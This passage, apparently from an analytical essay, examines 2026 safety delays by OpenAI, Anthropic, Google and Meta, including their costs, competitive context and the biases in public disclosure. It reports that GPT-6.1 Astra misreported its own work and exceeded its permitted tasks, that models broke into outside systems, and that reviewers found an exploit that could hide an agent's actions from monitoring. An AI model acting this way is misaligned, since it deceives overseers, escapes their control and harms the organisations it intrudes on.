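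OpenAI used its 11-day pause to find and repair specific flaws, which counters an old objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause. It may not have found them all. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

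On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

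OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2, 50 days later, on 17 November, despite its High rating for self-improvement. The company had withheld one model because of its behaviour, then released another with a more dangerous ability. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so customers and safety staff wanted much the same thing from this delay.

In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He could use the delay to argue against common limits, since it suggested that a company can judge for itself when to wait.

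Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a wait of at least six weeks, to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

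Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

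Anthropic also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delays "costly" and that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on better ones during a 14-day waiting period. This slows research only slightly at first. If a new model would speed up research by 10%, waiting 14 days loses about 1.4 days' worth of progress (14 × 0.10). If the model would double the speed, the same wait loses 14 days' worth. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when AI is accelerating research fastest, which is also when the company has the most reason to shorten the wait or make an exception.

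### What rivals did and what restraint cost

Each time a developer held back, its competitors carried on.

| Decision | What rivals were doing | Known effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays its open-weight model (July 2025) | xAI had just launched Grok 4 | No visible loss |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April 2026) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber ability that month | Fewer customers for its strongest model, but a valuation of $965 billion by the end of May |
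| OpenAI pauses training (September 2026) | Anthropic and Google were preparing new models | "A real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day; Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon within days | No new flagship model at its developer conference |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November 2026) | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2; Google was expanding its Gemini 4 family | At least six weeks lost, which Amodei called "very substantial"; shares up 15.9% that day |

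Google released models faster than any other developer that autumn. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model ranks third on an independent intelligence index, just behind larger and slower models. But Google restricted Argon, the most powerful of the four, and Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the company planned to offer a version of Neon for cybersecurity only to selected organisations.

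OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground by shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. On one test of long practical tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, and then got a better one. Some may have moved to a competitor in the meantime, but OpenAI gave no figures for lost users or revenue when it described the drawbacks of its September pause.

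Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 to close at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster. The delayed model would not have reached customers for months anyway, and Anthropic could still sell its existing models.

A single day's trading is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and its value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion, a far larger move than the rise on 30 November. Other news may also have contributed to the rise. At about the same time, the company published a paper on how its models can break encryption technology, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). Some buyers may have concluded from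 the company's worries about its models that the models were very good.

Restraint can also attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a mechanism for a race to the top, but the only evidence for it is his own account. thezvi worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

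Six weeks is also short compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old pace, or about 1.8 times a full year's progress at that pace. The delay gives its safety staff useful time but does not return Anthropic to its 2025 speed.

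### Whether restraint came only after incidents

Sceptics can argue from the timing of these delays that competition determines how fast developers move until something goes wrong in public, and that developers then slow down for as long as the embarrassment lasts. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its models had accessed systems they should not have, and Anthropic delayed pretraining only after a summer in which its models had broken into three organisations.

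Before the incidents of July, developers had held back products without a public accident forcing them to. Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022 and restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI delayed its open weights in 2025. In each case, the company could still train a successor. Among the public cases, developers stopped or postponed training only after the July incidents. Delaying training is a greater sacrifice in a race than delaying a launch, because the company may fall behind its competitors as well as lose sales.

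Some people see the same events as proof that companies can hold back under pressure, and they also have good examples. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 on the day its main rival launched a model and on the eve of its own developer conference. Anthropic delayed its next model less than two weeks after the largest stock market debut on record, when it had new shareholders to please. In the simplest race models, a company with a close rival and a strong dislike of losing would not have held back in either case.

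OpenAI was under pressure from government as well as competitors when it shelved GPT-6.1. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Asianet Newsable. Drug makers routinely face this kind of pressure. If fear of courts and Congress explains part of OpenAI's caution, then outside pressure works, and the decision doesn't show that companies can be left alone.

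Even when a developer appears to choose safety over speed, its motives are hard to separate. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the short term, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. For example, a developer short of chips or unhappy with its training data might have to wait anyway, and could truthfully say it was using the time for safety.

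Few of these decisions followed from written capability thresholds. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions in September because the model had reached a threshold. But no threshold obliged Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview or delay its next model, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for dishonesty and overreach, which its framework does not list among the abilities it tracks. In these cases the companies used judgement that went beyond their published rules. That reflects well on the people who made the decisions, but it leaves the public with few written commitments to hold their successors to.

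All the delays were also shorter than the usual gap between competitors. No leading developer has yet paused training until a rival pulled clearly ahead and then kept it paused. Amodei thinks Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

### What employees asked for and what stays hidden

In July 2026, some employees of the leading developers wrote in a letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate.

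The letter did not ask any single employer to stop. That fits the view that each company would accept a delay if the others did too, and it allowed people who disagreed about how much delay was needed to sign. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the request more precisely as controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of capability. It also suggests that domestic rules might have to come before an international agreement. Within two months of the letter, Amodei and Altman had publicly called for a slower pace. The staff may have influenced them, but that summer's break-ins are an equally good explanation.

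In an earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Those protections could easily fail to cover an employee who reported a rushed test or an overruled objection.

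Even events that become public often emerge late. According to KTVU, Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that its strongest models were still on hold.

A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety and to keep quiet about cutting a test short. Suppose developers faced 50 conflicts between safety and speed. They held back in 10 and announced all of them, and they pressed ahead in the other 40, of which outsiders discovered 5. The public would know of 15 decisions and see restraint in two-thirds of them, although developers held back in only one-fifth of all 50 conflicts.

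The public cases could also understate developers' restraint. A company may abandon a dangerous model before anyone outside has heard of it, or spend an extra month on testing without having announced a release date. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such decisions there were, so the public cases show that developers sometimes hold back, but not how often.
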